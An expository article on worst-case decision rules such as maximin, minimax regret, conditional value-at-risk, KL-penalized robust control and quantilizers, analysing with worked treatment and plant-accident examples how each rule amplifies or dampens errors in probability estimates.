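# Worst-case decision rules and errors in probability estimates

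## The rules, the estimates they use and the ways those estimates go wrong

A worst-case decision rule ranks options by how badly each could turn out. Statisticians and economists developed such rules for people who cannot put trustworthy probabilities on what will happen, and AI researchers use them for programs that act on imperfect estimates. The standard alternative is to weigh every outcome by its probability, but a wrong probability can then make a bad option look like the best one. Worst-case rules are meant to give some protection against this, but most of them also need estimates, such as a range of possible probabilities or a measure of how uncertain each option is. These estimates usually come from the same data and judgement as the probabilities, and they can be wrong too. The caution can then limit the damage or add to it, depending on the rule and the kind of error.

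### Estimates, utilities and the plug-in rule

A probability estimate, written p̂, is the number a person or program assigns to an event whose true probability is p. A utility, written u(a, s), measures how good the outcome is if one picks option a and the world is in state s.

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for an illness the patient may not have. Treatment is worth +1 if the illness is present and −3 if it is absent. Not treating is worth 0. If p is the probability that the illness is present, treatment is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3 on average, which equals the value of not treating when p = 0.75.

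The plug-in rule picks the option with the highest expected utility, Σₛ p̂(s) u(a, s), as if the estimated probabilities were correct. A doctor who follows it with an estimate of 0.80 calculates an expected utility of +0.2 for treatment and treats the patient.

In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, the mathematicians Aldous and Bruss (2020) use forecasting tournaments to answer the objection that a single patient or election has no "true probability" for an estimate to miss. Contestants state probabilities and receive a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). For a forecast q of an event with true probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for every contestant, so over many questions the difference between two contestants' scores shows whose squared error, (q −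 p)², is smaller, even though nobody ever observes p.

### Rules that guard against bad outcomes

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is best, which is the one with the highest minₛ u(a, s). It uses no probabilities, but it does depend on the list of possible states. The econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this a list of "known unknowns" and notes that decision theory does not cover anything missing from it. If the doctor's list omits the state in which the patient is healthy, the lowest utility listed for treatment is +1.

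Maximin expected utility, also called Gamma-maximin, uses an ambiguity set M, the set of probability distributions that the decision maker treats as possible. It picks the option whose lowest expected utility across M is highest, which is the option a that maximizes min over p in M of Σₛ p(s) u(a, s). The rule reduces to the plug-in rule when M contains only one distribution and to maximin when M contains every distribution.

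Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. A gambler who picks one probability from that range and maximizes expected utility will bet on tails if the number is below 0.4, take a mixed bet (which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails) if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and bet on heads if it is higher. The choice depends on a number the gambler more or less made up. Maximin expected utility selects a different bet, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands, because the mixed bet's expected payoff could be as low as 2.28. No single probability would make the fixed-payoff bet the best of the six.

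Minimax regret picks the option a with the smallest maximum regret across states, maxₛ [max over d of u(d, s) − u(a, s)], where d runs over all available options. The bracketed term is the regret in state s, meaning the shortfall from the best option in that state. The rule requires a list of scenarios, which can be different values of p, and the full menu of options, because the menu determines which option is best in each scenario. Manski remarks that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

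The lower confidence bound comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot run new trials. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write the rule as picking the option with the highest r̂(a) − b(a): the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1 their penalty is

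b(a) = √( log(2K/δ) / 2N(a) ),

where K is the number of options, N(a) is how often option a appears in the record, and δ sets the confidence level. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to decisions that unfold in many steps. Their penalty has to be at least as large as the error that a finite sample introduces into the estimated value of what comes next. For an action that the record never shows, they set it as high as the whole range of possible values. They prefer a version that also uses the observed variance, so that the penalty is smaller where the value of what comes next hardly varies.

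The quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimizes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed it as an alternative to maximizing. It needs a base distribution D, a trusted or learned distribution over actions. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses Taylor's definition, in which the agent ranks actions by estimated utility and then samples with probability Q(a) = D(a)/q inside the top fraction q and zero below it, with any remaining probability going to the action at the cutoff. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks at random from the best-rated tenth of what D would do. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best-rated action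 that D could produce. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. Carey connects this to worst-case reasoning by asking which strategy has the best guaranteed performance when the utility function leaves something out, and quantilizers do under certain conditions on what is missing. The result depends heavily on D, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, asks where a "trusted" distribution would come from.

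The rules give different recommendations for the same patient. Suppose the doctor's estimate is 0.80 and the doctor considers values from 0.65 to 0.90 possible. Let the uncertainty penalty be 0.3 for treating and zero for not treating, because nobody has to estimate the value of not treating. Suppose also that past doctors treated 30% of such patients and that q is 0.5.

| Rule | Input besides the utilities | Calculation | Decision |
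|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Estimate 0.80 | 4 × 0.80 − 3 = +0.2, against 0 | Treat |
| Maximin | The list "ill, not ill" | Worst outcome −3, against 0 | Do not treat |
| Maximin expected utility | Range 0.65 to 0.90 | 4 × 0.65 − 3 = −0.4, against 0 | Do not treat |
| Minimax regret | Range 0.65 to 0.90 | Largest regret 0.4 if treating, 0.6 if not | Treat |
| Lower confidence bound | Estimate 0.80, penalty 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, against 0 | Do not treat |
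| Quantilizer | Estimate 0.80, base rate of treatment 30%, q = 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | Treat with probability 0.6 |

### Noise, miscalibration and manipulation

Random noise is the chance error in an estimate made from a finite sample. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate it with an option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a rival that gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose the record contains 500 trials of the steady option and one trial of the rival, which happened to give 1. Choosing the highest average means picking the rival, whose estimated reward is 1 but whose true average is 0.25. At δ = 0.05, the penalty formula subtracts about 1.48 from the rival's estimate and 0.07 from the steady option's. The rival then scores −0.48 and the steady option 0.43, so the steady option is correctly chosen. Although noise doesn't systematically raise or lower any single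 estimate, the highest estimate among many rarely tried options tends to belong to one that got lucky. *Embedded Agency* calls this effect "regressional" and lists it as one of four forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they select hard on it.

More data reduces noise but does not correct systematic miscalibration. Forecasts are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given probability 0.7 happen 70% of the time. A miscalibrated source repeatedly errs in the same direction. Manski's standard example is missing data. If a clinic's records lack the diagnosis for 20% of patients, and 80% of the others turned out to be ill, then the true share of ill patients lies anywhere between 0.64 and 0.84, however many patients the clinic adds. That interval includes the break-even point of 0.75. A doctor who assumes that the missing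 patients resemble the rest will report 0.80 with great confidence.

An uncertainty penalty also stops helping here. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner with plentiful data and a wrong model of how rewards depend on the situation. The learner confidently fits the wrong function, and pessimism does not protect against this error. The penalty b(a) is based on the number of observations, so it shrinks as data accumulate even though the bias stays the same.

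Forecasters who track their results can correct some miscalibration. Aldous and Bruss give the example of someone who finds that only 15% of the events they rated at 20% occur, and who then says 15% whenever their method produces 20%. But calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 0.9 chance of being ill and the other half 0.6, and the clinic gives everyone 0.75. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat, since treating everyone and treating no one both have an average payoff of 0. A doctor who could tell the groups apart would treat only the first and gain an average of 0.3 per patient across both groups.

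Deliberate manipulation differs from both because someone with a stake in the decision chooses the error. The drug's seller might give the doctor selected cases, or a patient who wants the drug might exaggerate symptoms. A clean track record is weaker evidence against this kind of error than against the other two because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over.

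### What an error costs

An estimation error can distort the value a rule assigns to an option, change which option the rule selects, or both. If the patient's true probability is 0.90 and the doctor estimates 0.80, the calculated value of treatment is 0.2 instead of 0.6, but the doctor treats either way and the patient loses nothing. If the true probability is 0.74 and the doctor estimates 0.76, the calculated value is off by only 0.08, but the doctor wrongly treats and the patient loses 0.04 on average. In the example of the lucky rival, the estimate overstates the reward by 0.75, while the bad choice loses 0.25.

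For the plug-in rule, Aldous and Bruss find that the loss from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error in the probability, if the decision is how much of something to do and the payoff varies smoothly with the amount. The error shifts the chosen amount roughly in proportion, and a small shift lowers the payoff very little because the payoff curve is flat near the best amount. Betting at even odds is an example. If the event has probability 0.5 + δ (δ is now the bettor's edge) and the bettor stakes a small fraction x of their wealth, the wealth grows at a rate of about 2xδ − x²/2, which is highest at x = 2δ. A bettor who misjudges the edge by ξ, and still believes it is positive, stakes 2(δ + ξ) and gets a growth rate of about 2(δ² − ξ²). The error therefore reduces the growth rate by 2ξ², and a bettor who estimates the edge at double its true value gains nothing.

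A small error in the estimate can do more harm in a single case when the options are separate, because it can switch the decision from one option to another. For a patient with a true probability of 0.70, an estimate of 0.74 causes no loss, while an estimate of 0.76 or 0.99 causes a loss of 0.2. Aldous and Bruss derive the general formula for a wedding party choosing between an indoor and an outdoor venue. Applied to the treatment decision, it gives a loss of 4 × |p − 0.75| whenever the true probability p and the estimate p̂ fall on opposite sides of 0.75, and zero otherwise.

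Averaged over many patients, the loss is again proportional to the square of the error. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every estimate is too high by e, only patients whose true probabilities lie within e below 0.75 get the wrong decision. They lose 2e on average, so the average loss across all patients is 2e², which is 0.02 for an error of 0.1 and 0.08 for an error of 0.2. Estimates that are too low by e produce the same average loss. A manipulator, however, can choose the patient. Someone who can push an estimate up by 0.1 does the most harm with a patient whose true probability is just above 0.65, where the loss is close to 0.4, or twenty times the average. The worst loss under manipulation is therefore proportional to the error rather than to its square.

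The squared-error baseline has other limits. Aldous and Bruss leave out unlikely events with large consequences, for which they consider squared error the wrong measure. That exclusion matters here because rare disasters are among the main reasons people use worst-case rules. In one of their models, a duel in which each side misjudges the other's aim, the effect is proportional to the error, not to its square, though they attribute this to a rather arbitrary choice of how to measure skill.

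A rule's amplification factor is the change an estimation error causes in its valuation or realized loss, divided by the change the same error causes under the plug-in rule. For example, an overestimate of 0.05 raises the plug-in value of treatment by 0.2. If it raises the value under another rule by 0.4, that rule has a factor of 2 and enlarges the error. If it raises the value by 0.1, the factor is 0.5. For realized losses, one has to average over many cases before dividing, because the plug-in rule may well lose nothing in a single case, which makes the ratio meaningless.

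A rule with a low factor can still lead to a high average loss. Plain maximin doesn't use probabilities, so errors in them can't change its choice and its factor is zero. But it leaves a patient who is 95% likely to be ill untreated, at an average loss of 0.8, even when the doctor's estimate is exactly right.

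## Exact analysis of maximin over a set of probabilities

Maximin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility over an ambiguity set M, so errors in the estimated probabilities affect the decision through M. Their effect depends on the shape of M. With some shapes an error shrinks slightly or stays the same, and with others it is multiplied by twenty or more.

Suppose a plant operator has records of 1,000 runs, one of which ended in an accident. A normal run has utility 0 and an accident has utility −10. The estimated probability of an accident is 0.001, so the expected utility of another run is −0.01. If two of the 1,000 runs had ended in accidents, the estimate would be 0.002 and the expected utility −0.02. Under the plug-in rule, which treats the estimate as the true probability, the second accident therefore lowers the value of a run by 0.01.

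### Contamination

Suppose the operator thinks that the estimated distribution p̂ is right except for a share ε of cases, about which they know nothing. M then contains every mixture (1 − ε)p̂ + εr, where r can be any distribution. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the lowest value comes from the r that puts all its weight on the worst outcome:

V = (1 − ε) × (estimated expected utility) + ε × (worst utility).

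An error in p̂ affects only the first term, where it is multiplied by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the extra accident lowers the value of a run by 0.0095 instead of 0.01.

Errors in ε are more serious than errors in p̂. A small increase in ε lowers V by the size of the increase times the difference between the estimated expected utility and the worst utility. For the operator this difference is almost 10, so an error of 0.01 in ε changes the value by about 0.1, ten times as much as doubling the accident probability does. If an accident had a utility of −1,000, the same error would change the value by about 10. The rule is therefore robust to errors in p̂ but sensitive to ε, for which the operator may have much less evidence.

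The caution also can change the choice only when the options have different worst outcomes. If every option could end in the same disaster, the ε term is the same for all of them, and the operator makes the plug-in choice whatever ε is.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. Mansouri (2026) explains in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* that it equals the worst expected result over all distributions that give no outcome more than 1/α times its estimated probability. Maximizing it is therefore maximin over a set of probabilities, where the set M contains those distributions. With α = 0.05, M includes distributions that make an accident up to twenty times as likely as estimated.

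If an accident's estimated probability p is below α, the worst case raises it to p/α. The value of a run is then −10p/α, which is −0.2 for an estimate of 0.001 and −0.4 for 0.002. The one extra accident lowers the value by 0.2, so the amplification factor is 1/α = 20. Once p reaches α, the worst fraction α of outcomes consists entirely of accidents. The value then stays at −10 however much further the estimate rises, so the factor drops from 20 to zero.

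The effect of errors in general is also bounded by a multiple of 1/α. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) proves that, for total rewards between 0 and H, conditional value-at-risk changes by at most 2H/α times the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For losses between 0 and B, Mansouri shows that replacing one of n records can move the estimate by exactly B/(nα), up to a maximum of B, whereas it can move an ordinary average by only B/n. He also shows that random error shrinks with the square root of nα instead of n. At α = 0.05, the operator's 1,000 records therefore give about as much precision as 50 would for an ordinary average, because information about the worst twentieth of cases comes mostly from that twentieth.

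### The KL penalty of Hansen and Sargent

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a rule from engineering for decision makers who have a model but distrust it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe it as a game against a malevolent opponent who changes the probabilities after the decision maker has chosen. The opponent pays a price for moving away from the model, equal to t times the KL divergence between the altered distribution q and the estimate p̂. The value of an option is

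V = min over q of [ Σ q(s) u(s) + t Σ q(s) log( q(s)/p̂(s) ) ].

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets t (his θ) as the degree of trust in the estimate. When t is infinite, the rule is the plug-in rule, and as t approaches zero, it approaches plain maximin.

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(s) to zero shows that the opponent's best choice is proportional to p̂(s) exp(−u(s)/t), which makes bad outcomes exponentially more likely. To make these weights sum to one, divide by Z = Σ p̂(s) exp(−u(s)/t). For this q, the quantity u(s) + t log(q(s)/p̂(s)) equals −t log Z in every state, so the minimum is

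V = −t log E[ exp(−u/t) ],

where E is the average under p̂.

For the operator, let t = 2. The exponential is 1 for a normal run and e⁵, about 148.4, for an accident. With an accident probability of 0.001, the average is 1.147 and V is about −0.275. With a probability of 0.002, the average is 1.295 and V is about −0.517. The increase in accident probability lowers expected utility by 0.01 and the robust value V by about 0.24, which is 24 times as much.

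The factor depends heavily on t and on the loss L from an accident. For a very rare accident, it is close to (t/L)(exp(L/t) − 1), which is 29 for the operator but would be 4.5 at t = 4 and about 2,200 at t = 1. The factor falls as accidents become more likely, and it is less than 1 when their probability is above about 0.19. This happens because the plug-in rule and the KL-penalized rule agree at both ends, where a run is worth 0 if accidents are impossible and −10 if they are certain. Since the KL-penalized value falls faster than expected utility at first, it has to fall more slowly later. The KL-penalized rule therefore enlarges errors in the probabilities of rare disasters, which are the hardest to estimate, and reduces errors in the probabilities of common ones.

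Whether this does any harm depends on the operator's options. Suppose the operator can cancel the run by accepting a sure loss of c. If the true probability is 0.001, cancelling is worthwhile only when c is below 0.01. With the correct estimate, an operator using the KL-penalized rule cancels whenever c is below 0.275, and so can lose about 0.265 more than necessary in expectation. With an estimate of 0.002, the threshold rises to 0.517 and the possible excess loss grows by 0.24. The same error makes a plug-in operator lose at most 0.01 more than necessary. Now suppose the true probability is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001. The plug-in operator wrongly goes ahead whenever c is between 0.01 and 0.02. The KL-penalized operator cancels in all those cases, and would fail to cancel a run worth cancelling only if the true probability were above 0.0275, more than 27 times the estimate.

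Another version of the rule limits the divergence instead of penalizing it. M then contains every distribution whose KL divergence from p̂ is at most η, which makes the rule an ordinary case of maximin expected utility. Hansen and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent if t and η are chosen to match. But the matching values depend on the estimate, so an error in the estimate breaks the equivalence. At t = 2, the opponent chooses a distribution with a divergence of 0.51 when the estimate is 0.001 and 0.89 when it is 0.002. An operator who kept the limit at 0.51 would get a factor of about 20 instead of 24. With a limit of 0.01, the factor is about 3.

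### Adding a scenario to plain maximin

Plain maximin ignores probabilities, so the relevant errors are in the list of scenarios. Suppose option A beats option B by 6 in every scenario on a planner's list. Someone then adds a disaster in which A has a utility of −100 and B has a utility of −99.9. Maximin switches to B, giving up 6 in every other scenario to gain 0.1 in the disaster. Under contamination with ε = 0.01, A would keep nearly all of its lead.

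*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) makes this objection to minimax cost, the same rule stated in terms of costs. It studies long-lived infrastructure, where nobody can credibly attach probabilities to scenarios. In one example, a planner has to decide how much electricity generation to build in Britain, using scenarios that differ in how many homes will be heated with hydrogen. The cost of hydrogen pipes and equipment is irrelevant to the decision about power stations, but it helps determine which scenario is the worst, and the worst scenario determines the decision. The planner avoids arbitrary probabilities but has to make a similarly arbitrary choice of scenarios.

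They also show that if the planner maximizes expected utility with an exponential utility function, the costliest scenario eventually dominates as risk aversion increases, however small its nonzero probability. This is the same limit as t approaching zero in the KL-penalized rule.

### The same error under each rule

The table applies each rule to the operator's two estimates. The fixed-margin row assumes that the true probability is within 0.01 of the estimate.

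| Rule | Value at estimate 0.001 | Value at estimate 0.002 | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.010 | −0.020 | 1 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.05 | −0.510 | −0.519 | 0.95 |
| Fixed margin of 0.01 | −0.110 | −0.120 | 1 |
| KL budget, η = 0.01 | −0.082 | −0.111 | 3 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, α = 0.05 | −0.200 | −0.400 | 20 |
| KL penalty, t = 2 | −0.275 | −0.517 | 24 |
| Plain maximin | −10 | −10 | 0 |

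The factor depends on whether the pessimistic adjustment changes with the estimate, not on how cautious the rule is. A fixed margin adds the same 0.01 to any probability, while conditional value-at-risk multiplies the probability, and therefore any error in it, by 20. At the estimate of 0.001, contamination is more pessimistic about the run than conditional value-at-risk, but the extra accident hardly changes its result.

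*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) gives a general account of this for small sets. Distributionally robust optimization is operations researchers' name for maximin over a set of probabilities. The paper shows that the worst-case expected cost is approximately the ordinary expected cost plus a penalty for spread, and that the shape of the set determines how spread is measured. The measure is the standard deviation for sets based on KL divergence and similar smooth measures, and the range (the gap between the highest and lowest cost) for sets based on total variation. The fixed margin in the table is a total variation set, and the range is 10 whether the probability of an accident is 0.001 or 0.002. The standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.45, so a rule that penalizes it adds to the original error.

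The rules with multiplied probabilities also fail to guard against an outcome whose estimated probability is 0. If the 1,000 records contained no accident and the operator took 0 as the estimate, twenty times the estimate would still be 0, and any distribution that allows accidents would have infinite KL divergence. The cautious value of a run would then be 0, the same as the plug-in value. Contamination and the fixed margin still guard against the accident, as long as it is on the list of outcomes.

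### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

The doctor from the treatment example faces a more balanced decision. Treatment has an expected utility of 4p − 3, so it is worthwhile from p = 0.75. If the doctor allows for an error of 0.1 in either direction, the lowest expected utility of treatment is 4(p̂ − 0.1) − 3, and a doctor following maximin treats only when the forecast p̂ is at least 0.85.

If the forecasts run 0.1 too high, a forecast of 0.85 means a true probability of 0.75, and the cautious doctor makes every decision correctly. The plug-in doctor treats patients whose true probability is as low as 0.65 and loses up to 0.4 on each one below 0.75. If the forecasts run 0.1 too low, the cautious doctor treats only patients whose true probability is at least 0.95, and forgoes almost 0.8 on a patient just below that point. The plug-in doctor starts treating at 0.85 and forgoes at most 0.4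 on any patient. The averages below assume that patients' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Forecasts | Plug-in: largest loss | Plug-in: average loss | Maximin: largest loss | Maximin: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 too low | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Maximin thus reduces the loss from optimistic errors and increases the loss from pessimistic ones. If half of the patients get forecasts that are too high and half get forecasts that are too low, the average loss is 0.04 under maximin, twice the 0.02 under the plug-in rule, even though the allowance of 0.1 is exactly right.

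The calculation extends to other margins. Suppose the doctor allows for an error of m, and the forecasts run too high by b on average, with random scatter of variance σ² around that. As long as the errors are small and unrelated to the true probabilities, the average loss is 2[(m − b)² + σ²] under maximin and 2[b² + σ²] under the plug-in rule. The scatter adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect which rule does better. The margin reduces the average loss only if b is greater than m/2. For example, allowing for an error of 0.1 helps only if the forecasts run more than 0.05 too high on average. Unbiased noise is therefore no reason for a margin here, at least for someone who cares about average results. The answer may differ when there are many options, because the highest estimate then tends to be too high by chance.

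Which errors count as optimistic depends on how the doctor describes the outcomes. Suppose the doctor now includes the harm that the illness does whether or not it is treated, by subtracting 4 from both options whenever the patient is ill. An ill patient then has a utility of −3 with treatment and −4 without it, and a healthy patient −3 with treatment and 0 without it. The difference between treating and not treating is the same as before in each state, so under the plug-in rule the doctor still treats from a forecast of 0.75. But treatment is now worth −3 for certain, while not treating could be worth as little as −4(p̂ + 0.1), so under maximin the doctor treats from a forecast of 0.65. The maximin threshold is now below the plug-in threshold instead of above it, which protects the doctor against forecasts that are too low but loses up to 0.8 when they are too high. As in Anderson and Zachary's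 hydrogen problem, though in a milder form, a term that the decision cannot affect has changed the decision.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's case for the rule

An average-loss calculation assumes a distribution of patients and errors, and the main defence of maximin expected utility is for people who don't have one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also contains 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn is that colour. People commonly don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability can account for this, because preferring urn A when betting on black implies that black has a probability below one half in urn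 B, and preferring it when betting on red implies the same about red.

A set of probabilities does account for it. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet on urn B has a worst-case chance of winning of 40%, compared with 50% for urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that someone who knows too little to settle on one probability can reasonably consider several and judge each option by its lowest expected utility.

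They back this with a theorem. Under the independence axiom of standard expected utility theory, a person who prefers f to g must also prefer a lottery between f and h to the same lottery between g and h, for any h. They object that this ignores hedging. In urn B, flipping a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture can be better than either bet alone. They keep the axiom only when h pays the same in every state and so can't serve as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. They also make the usual assumptions that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and never favour an option that is worse in every state. A person's preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when the person acts as if maximizing the lowest expected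 utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

One step of their proof shows that, for any M, the error in an option's maximin expected utility is no larger than the largest error in the utilities of the outcomes. The amplification in the table comes entirely from how people build M from estimated probabilities.

### Where the set comes from

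The theorem does not cover that construction. It derives M from a person's choices, and it would apply just as well to a doctor who acts on a range of 0.2 to 0.3 for a patient whose true probability is 0.9. Hansen and colleagues raise the objection from an applied perspective, saying that a theory with a set of models has to explain how to specify the set. They also note that Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility does not explain where a person's single probability distribution comes from. That is a fair defense of the axioms, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a set. That person must justify both an estimate and a margin, while a follower of Savage has to justify only an estimate.

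They suggest starting from one model and including every model within a certain KL divergence of it. The radius should admit only models that would be hard to tell apart from the original with the available data. The operator can apply this test to t = 2, where the opponent's distribution gives accidents a probability of about 13%. If that were true, 50 runs without an accident would have a probability of about one in a thousand, so a fairly short clean record would rule it out. By this standard, t = 2 is far too cautious for someone with 1,000 records, and a higher t would also reduce the factor of 24. The test works less well for changes that have not happened yet, since past data cannot show that the plant will stay the same.

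Manski would derive the set from what the data leave open. For the clinic with 20% of its diagnoses missing and illness in 80% of the rest, the lower end of the set is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is contamination with ε = 0.2, where ε is the share of missing records. The clinic can count those, which removes much of the worry about errors in ε. It could narrow the range by assuming, say, that patients without a diagnosis are ill at least half as often as the others. But under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions give tighter conclusions that deserve less belief. The set is only as good as the assumptions behind it, though these are open to inspection.

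*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) separates doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any of them is. The decision maker lists models that have some scientific basis and penalizes distributions outside the list. With a KL penalty, the value of an option is the lowest value of −t log E[exp(−u/t)] over the listed models. The list is easier to defend because it no longer has to contain the truth, but the method does not reduce amplification. If the operator lists accident probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the rule selects 0.002 and then applies the exponential weighting to it. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) adds a hard limit to the penalty, so that researchers can exclude some kinds of error and apply the KL penalty only to the rest.

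*Objective and Subjective Rationality* also uses the set to define a comparison that one could defend to other people. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. Maximin then decides the cases this comparison leaves open. For the doctor with a forecast of 0.80 and a margin of 0.1, treatment is worth somewhere between −0.2 and +0.6, so neither treating nor doing nothing is objectively better. For such cases, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues adopt an axiom that the decision maker takes a sure option unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. This axiom seems to introduce the asymmetry between optimistic and pessimistic errors. Someone can accept the whole set and still doubt that "do nothing" is the right choice in every open case. Troffaes describes alternative rules that return every option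 not yet ruled out, and return fewer as the set shrinks. Maximin usually returns a single option even under complete ignorance, so a user who sees only the recommendation can't tell how much of it came from evidence.

Gotoh and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the set by plotting expected cost against sensitivity to error for sets of different sizes, then picking a point where a small increase in expected cost greatly reduces sensitivity. They criticize the habit of choosing a set that contains the truth with 95% or 99% confidence, since nothing connects those levels to good decisions, and they cite examples in which such sets led to high expected costs on new data. They also warn that a poorly chosen set can produce decisions more fragile than the plug-in decision. Simulations of investment portfolios can test choices of set against a known truth, and calibration guarantees offer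 another way to set the margin.

Decisions that unfold over time further constrain the set. The best plan under maximin today may no longer be best after some of the uncertainty has resolved, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One remedy is to enlarge M until the plans at different dates agree, but the operator would then be adding distributions to keep the plans consistent, whether or not those distributions were plausible. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, find that this enlargement can also lead to a degenerate decision problem once the decision maker worries that all the models are wrong.

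## Exact analysis of minimax regret and its dependence on scenarios and options

Minimax regret compares each option with the best available option in the same scenario, so any loss that all the options share cancels out. In the treatment example, this removes both of maximin's distortions. A symmetric margin for error no longer raises the threshold for treating, and redescribing the outcomes no longer changes it. But the choice depends on which scenarios and options the decision maker lists, and those lists can be wrong, just as a probability estimate can.

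### The treatment threshold

Suppose the doctor has a forecast p̂ and allows for an error of m in either direction. Treating is worth 4p − 3 more than not treating. If the doctor treats, the largest regret occurs at the lowest probability in the range and equals 3 − 4(p̂ − m). If the doctor does not treat, it occurs at the highest probability and equals 4(p̂ + m) − 3. The doctor therefore treats when

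4(p̂ + m) − 3 > 3 − 4(p̂ − m).

The 4m on each side cancels, leaving p̂ > 0.75. This is the plug-in threshold, so a forecast error does exactly as much harm as under the plug-in rule, and the amplification factor is 1.

The two rules differ because maximin does not count the benefit an untreated patient could miss. Manski gives the general formulas for two treatments, A and B, whose average outcomes lie between L_A and U_A and between L_B and U_B, respectively. Maximin picks A if L_A > L_B. Minimax regret picks A if U_B − L_A < U_A − L_B, which rearranges to L_A + U_A > L_B + U_B, so it picks the treatment whose range has the higher midpoint. Subtracting 4 from the outcomes of both options whenever the patient is ill moved maximin's threshold, but it leaves every regret unchanged, so the minimax-regret threshold stays at 0.75.

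A margin matters when it is lopsided. A doctor who thinks the forecasts may be up to 0.2 too high, but never too low, has a range from p̂ − 0.2 to p̂ and treats only when p̂ is at least 0.85. Minimax regret can correct for a bias this way, but only if the doctor already knows its direction. A range can also become lopsided unintentionally, because a probability cannot exceed 1. With a margin of 0.3 in each direction, this limit cuts off the upper end of the range and raises the treatment threshold to 0.80.

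The midpoint of a range can have the wrong sign even when the range contains the true effect. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, constructs a population of two equal groups in which treatment raises everyone's chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. An analyst who allows for hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can only bound the effect. In one group the bounds are about −0.302 and +0.298, so the midpoint is slightly negative and minimax regret withholds a treatment that helps. If the analyst pools the two groups, the midpoint is positive and the rule correctly treats everyone.

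The analysis so far assumes that the doctor makes a definite choice, but a doctor who may randomize can reduce the largest regret further. Cui shows that if the effect of treatment lies between a negative L and a positive U, treating with probability U/(U − L) minimizes the largest regret. For a forecast of 0.80 and a margin of 0.1, the effect lies between −0.2 and +0.6, so the doctor treats with probability 0.75, and the largest regret falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Manski reaches the same fraction for a planner who can give different treatments to different people.

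Randomizing has the same effect as moving the threshold at random by up to m in either direction. If the forecasts are off by e and the true probabilities are spread evenly, the average loss is 2(e² + m²/3) instead of 2e². When e and m are both 0.1, the average loss rises from 0.020 to 0.027. But the largest expected loss on any one patient falls from 0.4 to 0.2, because a small change in the forecast can no longer switch the decision completely. Randomizing is worth the higher average loss mainly when someone might choose the patient and the error together.

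### Minimax regret against minimax cost

The case for minimax regret over maximin is clearest when one scenario is terrible under every option. In the earlier example, a planner using maximin switched to option B because option A did slightly worse in a disaster. A's largest regret is 0.1 and B's is 6, so a planner using minimax regret keeps A.

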